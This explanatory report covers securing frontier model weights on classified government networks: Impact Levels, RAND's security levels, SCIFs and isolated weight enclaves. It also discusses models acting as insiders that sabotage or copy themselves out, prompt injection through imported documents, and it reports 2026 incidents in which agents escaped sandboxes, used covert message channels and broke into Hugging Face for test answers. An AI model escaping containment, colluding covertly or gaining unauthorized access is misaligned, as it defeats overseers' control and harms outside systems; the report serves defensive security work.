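# Running frontier AI models on secure government networks: protecting the weights, moving them in, and controlling their use

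## Model weights, closed networks and why the model has to come to the data

A large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, along with software that calculates with them. Governments, especially the US government, want to use the strongest models for secret work such as intelligence reports and war plans. The companies that develop these models, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They mostly sell access over the internet and keep the file to themselves. Secret work may not be sent to a lab over the internet, so a government has to bring the file, or something that runs it, to where the secrets are already kept. The lab and the government then depend on the same machines to keep the lab's file and the government's secrets from being copied.

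### What the weights are

A language model produces text by arithmetic. The software converts the user's text into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition to predict the next fragment of text. It then appends that fragment and repeats the calculation. The constants in this arithmetic are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the predictions fit an enormous body of text, then adjust them further until the answers satisfy the developer. Running the finished model is called inference. Inference normally does not change the weights, so a model does not learn a secret merely because somebody typed it in.

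The size of the weights file is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte each, two terabytes at two bytes, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte, a coarser rounding that usually reduces quality somewhat. The trillion is an illustrative figure, because the leading labs do not publish parameter counts for their strongest models. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized portable drive but is too large for the memory of a single current-generation AI chip, so inference on such a model spreads the weights over several chips.

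A copy of the file is as useful as the original because the same numbers in the same software give the same model. A thief still needs suitable chips, inference software and a description of how the layers fit together, but chips are for sale, and the other two are often stored on the same servers as the weights. The lab cannot watch the thief's prompts or cut off access, and the thief can retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The lab may not notice the theft, because the original is still in place, and it cannot disable the stolen copy the way it can disable a stolen password by changing it. Its one advantage is that a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

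A lab has to guard more than the weights file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for security against the most capable states, which is the top level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Besides the weights, it lists research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, inputs that an attacker could use to plant hidden behaviour, and outputs that an attacker could use to train an imitation. It sets three objectives for all of these assets: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the asset), integrity (nobody can alter it unnoticed) and availability (it works when its owner needs it). The draft is written for labs' own networks, and its main case is a lab close to automating its own research. Applying it to a government network is therefore an extension, though a fairly natural one.

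### Why secret prompts cannot go to the lab

In ordinary use, the model's weights stay in a data centre run by the lab or its cloud partner, and users send their prompts there. The browser encrypts each prompt, and machines in the data centre decrypt it, run the model and return the answer. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the provider's machines hold it in readable form. German (2026) points out in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that documents a user uploads may end up in later training, or in a temporary store that the provider can see into. A company can often settle this by contract. A government cannot do so for its secrets, because its rules govern where classified information may be physically stored and who may handle it, whatever a supplier promises.

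Classification formally marks information according to how much harm its disclosure would do to national security. The broadcaster DW lists three main levels in the United States: confidential, secret and top secret. To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance for its level and a job-related reason to see it ("need to know"). The most closely held intelligence is divided into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access.

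A prompt has the same classification as the material it contains. "How many American warships are in the Persian Gulf?" is a harmless question from a schoolchild, but if an analyst attaches three secret reports to it, the prompt and the answer are both secret. Even without the reports, the question may be sensitive if its wording reveals what the agency is looking for. Removing the documents and sending only the question to the lab is therefore not a safe way around the rule, and the model would lack the facts it needs to answer.

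Classified work happens on classified networks, which here means government networks approved for information marked secret or above. The Defense Department's main network for secret data is SIPRNet. People often describe such networks as air-gapped. In the strict sense, an air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. An air-gapped network can still span several sites, as in the design by Thiergart and colleagues, which has encrypted links between its sites and no link to anything else. But a secret network that exchanges files with a less secret one through an approved inspection device (a cross-domain solution) is connected to it and so has no air gap, however well the device works. An air gap also does not stop someone from walking out with a drive.

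The official rules for cloud services in effect require the computing to move inside the boundary. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, sets them out in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). A cloud service for secret data must run on infrastructure wholly separate from the provider's other infrastructure, and users reach it over private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits. Only a provider under contract to a federal department or agency may offer one. DISA nonetheless expects the service to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells commercially. Language models are supplied in the same way, with the agency getting a second copy of the service inside the boundary.

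### Impact Levels, and whether there is a seventh

DISA grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The grades are called Impact Levels, and the numbering skips 1 and 3.

| Level | Data it covers | How the department's users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy requires agencies to safeguard | Approved gateways from the department's unclassified network, NIPRNet |
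| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified data of national security systems | Approved gateways from NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet or other approved circuits |
| "IL7" | In official and press usage, classified information above IL6 | No entry in DISA's 2025 guides |

The last row lists IL7 because officials use the label. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)" networks, without defining IL7. (War Department is a secondary name for the Defense Department, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) traces to an executive order.) Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems",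 which seems right. The provider guide of January 2025 defines levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and leaves missions above secret to other policies. The companion guide for government customers, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), has the same four levels and the same exclusion.

The gap is an old one, although an earlier edition had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", on cloud services for information above secret. DISA removed it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). The resulting edition, DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016), notes instead that the intelligence agencies offer approved clouds above secret. Rules for such systems therefore exist, but they are not Impact Level rules.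 All this holds for the January 2025 edition. DISA has since issued newer releases, which could include a formal definition of IL7. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's guide to one of them, describes changes to personnel rules across IL4, IL5 and IL6. Unless a definition is found, readers cannot tell which requirements a company has met from its claim to be "approved for IL7".

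An Impact Level rates the government's data, not the model. The same weights can run at IL5 and at IL6, and they remain a company's trade secret rather than becoming classified when they run on a secret network. An IL6 approval therefore gives a lab little assurance that its weights are protected. Thiergart and colleagues treat IL6 as one of the baselines to build on and plan a detailed mapping from it to their own requirements, which would be unnecessary if IL6 already met those requirements.

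### Rooms and approvals

IL6 data must also be kept in facilities approved for classified processing at or above the data's level, under a configuration rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024). The strictest common type of facility is the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building that meets the intelligence agencies' construction standards and has their approval to hold compartmented intelligence. The standards, known as ICD 705 after the governing directive, cover walls and doors, intrusion alarms, access control, soundproofing, and stray electronic signals that an eavesdropper could use to reconstruct what a machine is doing. An IL6 server room need not be a SCIF, because secret information is not necessarily compartmented.

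Accreditation is an official's formal decision that a system or facility may handle information of a given sensitivity. A room built exactly to the SCIF standard is not a SCIF until the responsible official has accredited it. This matters for proposals to build AI data centres "to SCIF standard". Thiergart and colleagues borrow much of ICD 705 for labs, but in their scheme the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. Such a building might protect weights very well, but the government could not put a secret document in it.

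Cloud services need two authorizations. DISA's authorizing official first grants a provisional authorization to a particular service, not to the whole company. The government programme that wants to use the service then obtains an authority to operate for the system it builds there. If one company offers software on another company's approved cloud, the software inherits the cloud's compliance but still needs its own authorization. The same would apply to a lab offering its model as a service on another company's IL6 cloud. DISA calls the provisional authorization an acknowledgement of risk. The official has reviewed the remaining weaknesses and accepted them, and can later withdraw the authorization.

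### Protecting the data and protecting the weights

These facilities are designed to keep the government's prompts, documents and answers from outsiders and the lab, and to keep the lab's model weights from thieves and, in some arrangements, from the government.

German describes a system in which both the model's weights and the classified reports it uses need protection. An analyst who works on Iraq asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a private library of classified reports that she has clearance to read, and passes the relevant passages to a commercial model on secure servers. The model uses them to write an answer, and the system often deletes the exchange afterward. This process doesn't change the weights, and the reports are still stored only in the library.

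Suppose the lab delivers its weights to the agency as an ordinary file. The analyst's question and the secret reports stay on the closed network, where the lab can't see them. But any administrator who can read the server's disk can copy the model, and the lab has only a contract and the agency's discipline to rely on. If the analyst uses the lab's normal internet service instead, the weights stay in the lab's data centre, where no customer can touch them, but the secret reports are sent there with her question. Government data could also reach the lab when the model runs inside the closed network. Sealed hardware could stop the agency from reading the weights while the lab's monitoring software sends the prompts back to the lab for review.

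Encryption protects whoever holds the keys, so it is not enough by itself. DISA requires systems at every Impact Level to be able to encrypt the department's stored data with keys that only the department controls, which limits what the cloud company's staff can read. The department can also make its data unreadable by destroying the keys, without the company's cooperation. A lab that wanted the same assurance for its weights would need keys that the customer cannot use, even though the machines are in the customer's building.

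The two purposes can no longer be separated once an agency trains a model on its secrets. The weights then retain traces of the reports, and a well-chosen prompt may reveal some of them to a user with no need to know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whom German interviewed, said of this effect, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." The weights file would also hold both the lab's trade secret and the government's secrets, so the lab could not take it back for repair and the agency could not treat it as ordinary software. Keeping the documents in a library outside the weights avoids most of these problems, which is a good reason to prefer that design even where training would give better answers.

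### What counts as the facility, and the case of open weights

This report covers the network that holds the weights and the pipeline that carries models, updates and records in and out. The network includes the servers that run the model, the machines people use to reach it, and the rooms that house them. The pipeline matters because without updates the network would be running an ageing model within months, and because each delivery is a chance to smuggle something in or out. Records are easy to overlook, but a log of prompts that a lab wants to check for misuse is a secret document if it is on a secret network. The report covers the lab's own training centres only as the source of the model.

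Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. One of the companies in the May 2026 agreements is Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making open-source AI. Breaking Defense quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, calling open source "a new effort here at the department." When the weights are already public, the lab has little need to protect them, and limits on copying them out of the network would protect nothing. The government still has to protect its prompts, which are as secret as before.

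Tampering remains a danger. An attacker who altered the weights on the download site, on the drive that carries them in or on the server itself could produce a model that works normally until a certain phrase appears, and then leaves one class of ship out of its count. The agency can detect such changes by computing a short digital fingerprint (a hash) of the installed file and comparing it with the one the developer published through a trusted channel, because changing even one weight gives a different result. But a match only shows that the agency has the file the developer released, so the check would miss behaviour that somebody planted during training by adding poisoned text to the training data. An agency that trains an open model further on its own secret reports also has to worry about theft again, because its version is no longer the one that everybody can download.

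## Who might steal or alter the weights, and how security is graded

The usual scale for model weights sorts systems by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop, whereas Impact Levels sort cloud services by the government data they may hold. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including frontier lab security staff and government information security specialists.

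### Five classes of attacker, five levels

RAND first divided attacks into five classes, called OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity". Each class has a rough ceiling on people, time and money. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes one to one, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also applies the OC classes to the theft of research ideas.

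| Level | The operation it should stop | Who might mount one | Some measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, or better hackers attacking at random | Login with a second factor; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority work | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; tests by an outside team |
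| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | OC4: 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how much data can leave; processors that shield the weights while the model runs |
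| SL5 | OC5: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Weights on a completely isolated network or in sealed hardware; nobody ever alone with the system |

A class describes an operation, so the same intelligence agency can appear in several rows. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The security level a network needs therefore depends on how badly a foreign state wants what is on it. A server that holds both a frontier model and secret reports is presumably a more tempting target than a server that holds only one of them.

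RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" attacks of their class, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" attacks of its class. Even a system that will likely stop each attack may fail if attackers can try again. RAND gives no percentage, but suppose a system has a 95 per cent chance of stopping any one operation and a state makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent.

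RAND puts insiders in the third row with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider has far less money than a gang but starts with a badge and a password. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

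An administrator on a secret network who decides on her own to copy the weights and sell them is an OC3 insider. If a foreign agency recruited her, told her which logs to avoid and supplied a disguised storage device, the operation might belong to OC4 or OC5, even though she would still be copying the weights from the same keyboard. A network that can stop her when she acts alone may not stop her when she has the agency's help.

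Classes based on headcount and budget also go out of date quickly now that attackers use AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers working faster, across more of a target's systems and with fewer resources. CyberScoop's coverage concludes that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. That is probably too strong for OC4 and OC5, since a criminal with a good model still cannot tap a country's telephone network or offer accomplices legal protection. But a few people may now be able to do what RAND in 2024 expected of ten, so SL3 defences may have to stop more attackers.

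### From methods of attack to security measures

RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights (attack vectors), in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, tricking staff out of passwords, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. Others usually require an intelligence service, such as getting data out of a network that has no outside connection, or reading the faint signals that equipment gives off. The list also includes armed break-in and military takeover, which seem remote for an office in San Francisco but less so for a server at an overseas base. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public, or if most of those who commented thought it likely to emerge.

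The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method that the defence blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only a company that worries about states needs to defend against them.

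The higher levels also require redundancy, because a state is likely to have a stock of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers are independent if each would still hold after all the others had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails if any layer does.

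Strong security in one category does not make up for weak security in another, because an attacker may be able to reach the weights through either one. Armed guards, for example, do not protect against a compromised chip supplier. A system's security level is therefore closer to that of its weakest category than to the average.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed almost completely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents the levels as a way to calibrate effort and says explicitly that they are not a certifiable standard. The lower levels describe established good practice, while SL4 and SL5 are informed estimates that nobody has publicly tested against the attackers they are meant to stop.

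### The SL5 threat model

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data-centre companies. The main adversary in version 0.1, from March 2026, is RAND's top class of attacker, an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker is assumed to have expertise years ahead of anything public, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

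The billion-dollar figure measures capacity, and a state would not have to spend that much on each target. People often judge a system's security by what breaking in would cost, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a web browser. RAND warns that this is misleading for states, which already own such tools and use them many times, so the extra cost of one more target can be small.

An operation of this size can also patiently pursue several routes at once. It might place a technician with the firm that services the cooling system, keep an unreported flaw in the servers' operating system ready to exploit, and spend two years befriending somebody with access. RAND's measures therefore cover the whole supply chain from SL3 upwards, including the air conditioning.

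RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. It says weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. On a government network, the customer controls the building, the guards and many of the staff. If a lab also wants protection from its customer, the five levels are a poor guide, because a customer with the resources of OC5 would already be inside most of the defences.

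### Theft, tampering and denial of service

RAND graded protection against theft only, not against attacks such as poisoning the training data. So a system could meet SL5, RAND's top level, and still run an altered model. Thiergart and colleagues extend SL5 to cover integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a later design for sites that only run finished models, also covers integrity.

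For the lab, theft is probably the worst of these threats, because it can't be undone and gives the thief the result of the lab's whole investment. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

The government would suffer from a theft too, particularly if the thief were a military rival, but its own copy of the model would still give the right answers. Tampering is worse for an agency that relies on those answers, as in the earlier example of a model that leaves one class of ship out of its count. Thiergart warns that even covert sabotage, which is hard to detect and may take effect only gradually at first, could set its victim far back. She was referring to rivals damaging each other's AI research, but the same reasoning applies to intelligence analysis, where a small, steady bias could be mistaken for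 ordinary error.

The two sides are most likely to disagree about availability. At SL5, RAND puts the security of the weights well above keeping the system running. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a fault, even when the model is down and people need it. They also cannot recover a lost encryption key or whatever it protected. A lab with other copies can tolerate this, but a military headquarters using the model in a crisis might well prefer a weaker safeguard to waiting days for a repair. Strict safeguards can even help an attacker who only wants to stop the service, because disturbing the hardware may cause it to erase its keys.

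### The model as an insider

The model itself may also misuse its access. Thiergart argues that security staff should treat AI systems as a new type of insider, which could act with a scale and autonomy that existing programmes have never faced. Thiergart and colleagues include among the threats models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network, either because their goals differ from their developer's or because an attacker has compromised them. The first version of the standard has no measures specific to misaligned models. It relies on defences against states, which largely overlap with those needed against such models, and the group says that later versions will probably address the problem more directly.

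How much a model resembles an insider depends on what it can do besides produce text. If it only returns answers to an analyst's screen, it can't directly open the file that contains its weights, although it could still mislead the analyst. If it can run commands on the servers, it is closer to an administrator, and the permissions on its account matter as much as an administrator's. But the usual checks on administrators, such as interviews, reference calls and the threat of prison, don't apply to a model.

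An outsider can also use a well-behaved model in an attack. One of the 38 attack methods RAND lists is to write a prompt that makes the software around the model run code. On a closed network, the prompt could be hidden in the text of a document brought in from a less secret system.

A model can also break the rules of a classified network without bad intentions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access may show compartmented information to people not authorized to see it. This could leak a research idea between teams in a lab, and in an intelligence agency it would breach the need-to-know rule even if the information never left the building.

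One of RAND's SL4 tests, designed to check isolation in general, is also well suited to checking whether a model could escape. Staff place a program inside the protected system that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If the program ever succeeds, a model with the same permissions might too. Thiergart believes that no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than humans, and that strong containment only delays an escape.

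### Where the labs stand now

No lab has published an independent assessment of its security level. RAND (2024) listed urgent measures that frontier labs had not yet fully put in place, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It also judged that nobody could then protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate.

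The latest report, from the *Financial Times*, points to slow progress since then. It placed OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the account. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* relays on-the-record comments to the newspaper from two former officials. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

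The best evidence, which Gupta also reports, is Anthropic's admission in an earlier risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic also said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level. SL4 means stopping most standard operations by leading states, so Anthropic in effect places itself below SL4. Only the judgement of whether the two companies are at SL3 or just under it depends on the unnamed sources and Rosen.

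Very few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that the danger is small, because capable intruders often stay undetected for years. Many of RAND's government interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy isn't evidence that undiscovered thefts of weights have happened.

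In the same week as the *Financial Times* report, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. The agency also warned, Gupta reports, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. On a government network, this threatens the prompts and documents more than the weights, because a model stolen in encrypted form may be out of date by the time a thief can decrypt it, while the name of an intelligence source can stay sensitive for decades.

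### Does an IL6 approval imply SL4 or SL5?

It arguably does, because the staff of a secret network hold government clearances, the approved rooms are guarded, and users connect over private circuits. Labs have particular trouble matching the clearances. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of them, and leave open whether it would be enough without the government's help.

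RAND also ties its levels to government standards. SL3 includes the measures that contractors must take to protect controlled unclassified information. SL4 includes controls comparable to FedRAMP High, a demanding grade in the federal government's approval programme for cloud services. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top secret, compartmented intelligence. IL6 draws on FedRAMP High and covers secret data, so it seems to fall between SL4 and SL5.

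But each of those standards is only one requirement in a long list. SL4 also calls for hardware limits on outgoing data, processors that shield the weights in use, special-purpose hardware at every connection to the outside, and four independent layers of security. An IL6 approval is not evidence that a network has any of these, because the official who grants it judges how the system handles government data. The network's strengths alone cannot raise it to SL4, since good vetting does not make up for a missing limit on outgoing data. IL6 also falls short of the one government standard that RAND attaches to SL5, which starts above the secret level.

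An IL6 system can fall short even of SL3. At SL3 nobody, however trusted, may read the weights directly except on an isolated computer or network. It must have no outside connections or working ports, and it must be in a room where guards make sure that no storage devices go in or out. RAND would allow at most 50 people this access. A sealed server room on a secret base might qualify, but a server approved for secret data would not if it kept the weights as an ordinary file that administrators could copy from their desks across SIPRNet.

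RAND's SL4 measures are also difficult to apply to an agency, because they never allow third parties access to the weights, and to the lab the agency is a third party even if it is cleared. RAND does provide for customers who run a model on their own premises. At SL5 it expects them to receive the model inside sealed hardware that can answer prompts but cannot output the weights, though in 2024 it knew of no such device.

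Past breaches of classified systems are a weaker objection, because they cannot settle which level a network meets. RAND points to severe breaches at several US intelligence agencies, citing reports about leaks from the National Security Agency and hacking tools taken from the CIA. Like weights, these tools are valuable files that work just as well for whoever copies them. RAND's sources on human spying include the cases of Ana Montes, who passed secrets to Cuba while working for American intelligence, and Robert Hanssen, who passed secrets to Moscow while working for the FBI. Clearances and closed networks plainly do not stop everyone, but SL4 and SL5 only require a network to stop most attacks of their class, and intelligence agencies attract far more attempts than most organisations.

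The task force seems about right to treat IL6 as a base to build on. A secret network can offer a lab vetted people, guarded rooms and separation from the internet, which are slow and difficult to create from nothing. The lab would still have to check each protection specific to weights.

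## The isolated network and the enclaves that hold the weights

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a guarded building that houses a network with no outside connections. Inside that network is a smaller zone, the weight enclave, which contains the only machines that can read the weights. The draft is mainly for a lab's own research, so much of it concerns training runs and experiments that a site for government users would never host. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary controls to existing standards.

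### The building

The design divides floor space into Red Zones, where machines may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. Distance does not matter, so both can be in the same building. A terminal in San Francisco that can query a model in another state must be in a Red Zone, while a payroll computer next door to the servers can be in a Black Zone if nothing connects it to them.

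The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a closed shell, as in a SCIF, with no gaps around pipes, ducts or cables. Builders leave out windows unless a safety code requires them, and any windows must stay shut and block radio and optical signals. Fences and controlled areas around the shell make guards more likely to notice an intruder before he reaches it. Under the SCIF rules that the draft adopts, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, and within fifteen if it is in approved containers. Running servers are presumably closer to the first case.

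People enter and leave through a mantrap, a small vestibule between two interlocking doors. Sensors detect a second person, which stops an outsider from following an employee through. Everyone must also prove their identity in more than one way, so a borrowed badge alone is not enough.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed SCIFs for outside auditors of AI models. They explain that visitors can work freely inside but take away little more than they remember, because they hand in their phones and cannot carry paper or drives in or out. This protects weights very strongly, since copying a one-terabyte file by hand at five characters a second would take more than 6,000 years. A secret report is harder to protect this way, because anyone can memorise the name of a source.

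The government calls the SCIF rules on stray electronic signals TEMPEST. A Red Zone has shielding that blocks radio signals at the perimeter, and power equipment that hides telltale fluctuations in the machines' electricity use. Every device is wired, and staff remove or disable anything wireless. Cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are forbidden.

Racks that process the most sensitive models need a second shield, built to a National Security Agency (NSA) specification of 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. This reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. A thief is much more likely to capture a 32-byte encryption key from stray signals than a terabyte of weights, and the key would unlock an encrypted copy of the weights obtained elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions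 to send messages out. They leave open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, and whether an enclave needs a rack, a room or a building to itself.

The group would apply only some of the SCIF rules, depending on what the site has to protect. Soundproofing, for example, keeps outsiders from overhearing researchers discuss a training method or analysts discuss a secret report. A site that guards only weights and keys could arguably do without it.

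### The network and the links between sites

The network has no external connections, so staff cannot browse the web, log in from home or download software updates. Hackers therefore cannot get in the usual way, by finding a flaw in a machine that the internet can reach. They could still reach the network through the data that has to enter it, so the draft sends all outside data to a physically separate staging area for screening. The draft acknowledges, however, that no current screening reliably catches text or files designed to manipulate a model.

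One network can cover several sites, such as a data centre and an office in another city. Each link between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, with the second encrypting the output of the first. If a foreign agency knows of a flaw in one maker's device, or has persuaded someone at the company to plant one, the other device still protects the traffic. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". The draft counts suppliers as different if different companies make the devices. Two brands that rely on the same encryption software would therefore seem to pass, even though one flaw could defeat both.

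Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone run through a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with alarms that make the line difficult to tap unnoticed. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues require it for encrypted traffic too. This makes it harder for a state to collect the traffic and decrypt it later.

Conduit is practical between two buildings on a campus but hardly between two cities. The draft's overview describes it as a measure for "nearby connections", which is not quite consistent with the detailed rule, which covers all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone. Over long distances, the encryptors would have to provide nearly all the protection. The group singles out three unresolved questions as important to the whole design, and one is whether the encryptors can do this against the most capable states.

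### The weight enclave

Only work that needs direct access to the weights runs inside the enclave. This includes training, inference, fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations). Everything else, including less dangerous models, runs outside.

The enclaves receive requests and send answers over the surrounding network, so strictly speaking only the outer network is air-gapped, although the draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks". An attacker who is already on the outer network can try to get into an enclave through its guarded connection.

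Each enclave must be in a single facility. The chips that run or train a large model constantly exchange data at very high speed, and an enclave spread over two sites would have to send that traffic outside the facility. Enclaves at different sites must not have a direct network link. An intruder who controlled one enclave could use the link to attack the next, and a link fast enough to copy weights between enclaves would also let a thief take them quickly. Small messages can still travel between enclaves through the outer network, so banning direct links makes it harder, but not impossible, for an intruder to spread.

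Data that exceeds the outgoing transfer limit must travel on encrypted drives with physical safeguards. If the key travels separately, someone who steals a drive from the courier cannot read it.

Machines in the enclave run only code with a valid cryptographic signature. Developers write and test the code elsewhere, and an authorized person then signs it. An intruder who reaches one of the machines therefore cannot simply start a program that copies the weights. The signature proves who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but signed code can still contain flaws that the tests missed.

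The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, meaning any tool that runs commands as an engineer types them. Each typed line would be a new, untested program. Even the most trusted engineer cannot open a session there to try out a repair. The model may still write a program for her in the enclave, because generating text is ordinary inference, but she has to run it in a confined environment on the outer network.

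### One request, from the terminal to the model and back

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants a model whose weights are in another state to summarise some test results. She leaves her phone outside, passes through the vestibule into the office's Red Zone and types her request at a wired terminal. At the edge of the office, the two encryptors each add a layer of encryption to the request. It then crosses its first boundary, the office's shell, and travels to the data centre.

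The second boundary is the shell of the data centre. Matching devices there remove the two layers of encryption and put the request back on the outer network in readable form, unless the terminal also encrypted it for the model's chips. The third boundary is the edge of the enclave, where an interface allows requests to the model but blocks direct access to its files. Signed software inside the enclave passes the request to the chips, which are meant to keep the data unreadable to the rest of the machine.

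The answer crosses the same three boundaries in reverse order. At the enclave's edge, hardware limits how much data can leave per second, and software can remove the model's intermediate reasoning so that less data has to leave. The encryptors then protect the answer on its way back to San Francisco. If the researcher worked in the data centre, only the enclave's edge would separate her terminal from the model.

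The request and the answer travel hundreds of miles between buildings but never leave the air-gapped network. The user cannot email the summary to a colleague outside it. Somebody has to approve the summary's release and take it off the network.

### Agents that got out of contained tests in 2026

The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic tested this kind of isolation on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, although none of the environments followed the SL5 design. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's code can affect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company disabled internet access for many tasks but let the sandboxes reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. From May onward, agents exploited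 flaws in the service to reach the internet and also used it to leave messages for one another.

In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test tasks. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unapproved message channel between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, worked on the investigation with two METR staff. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's text, which beSpacific (2026) reposted under the same title, the team spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on that week. OpenAI itself is therefore the main source for the earlier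 escapes.

The cases Anthropic disclosed had simpler causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions there.

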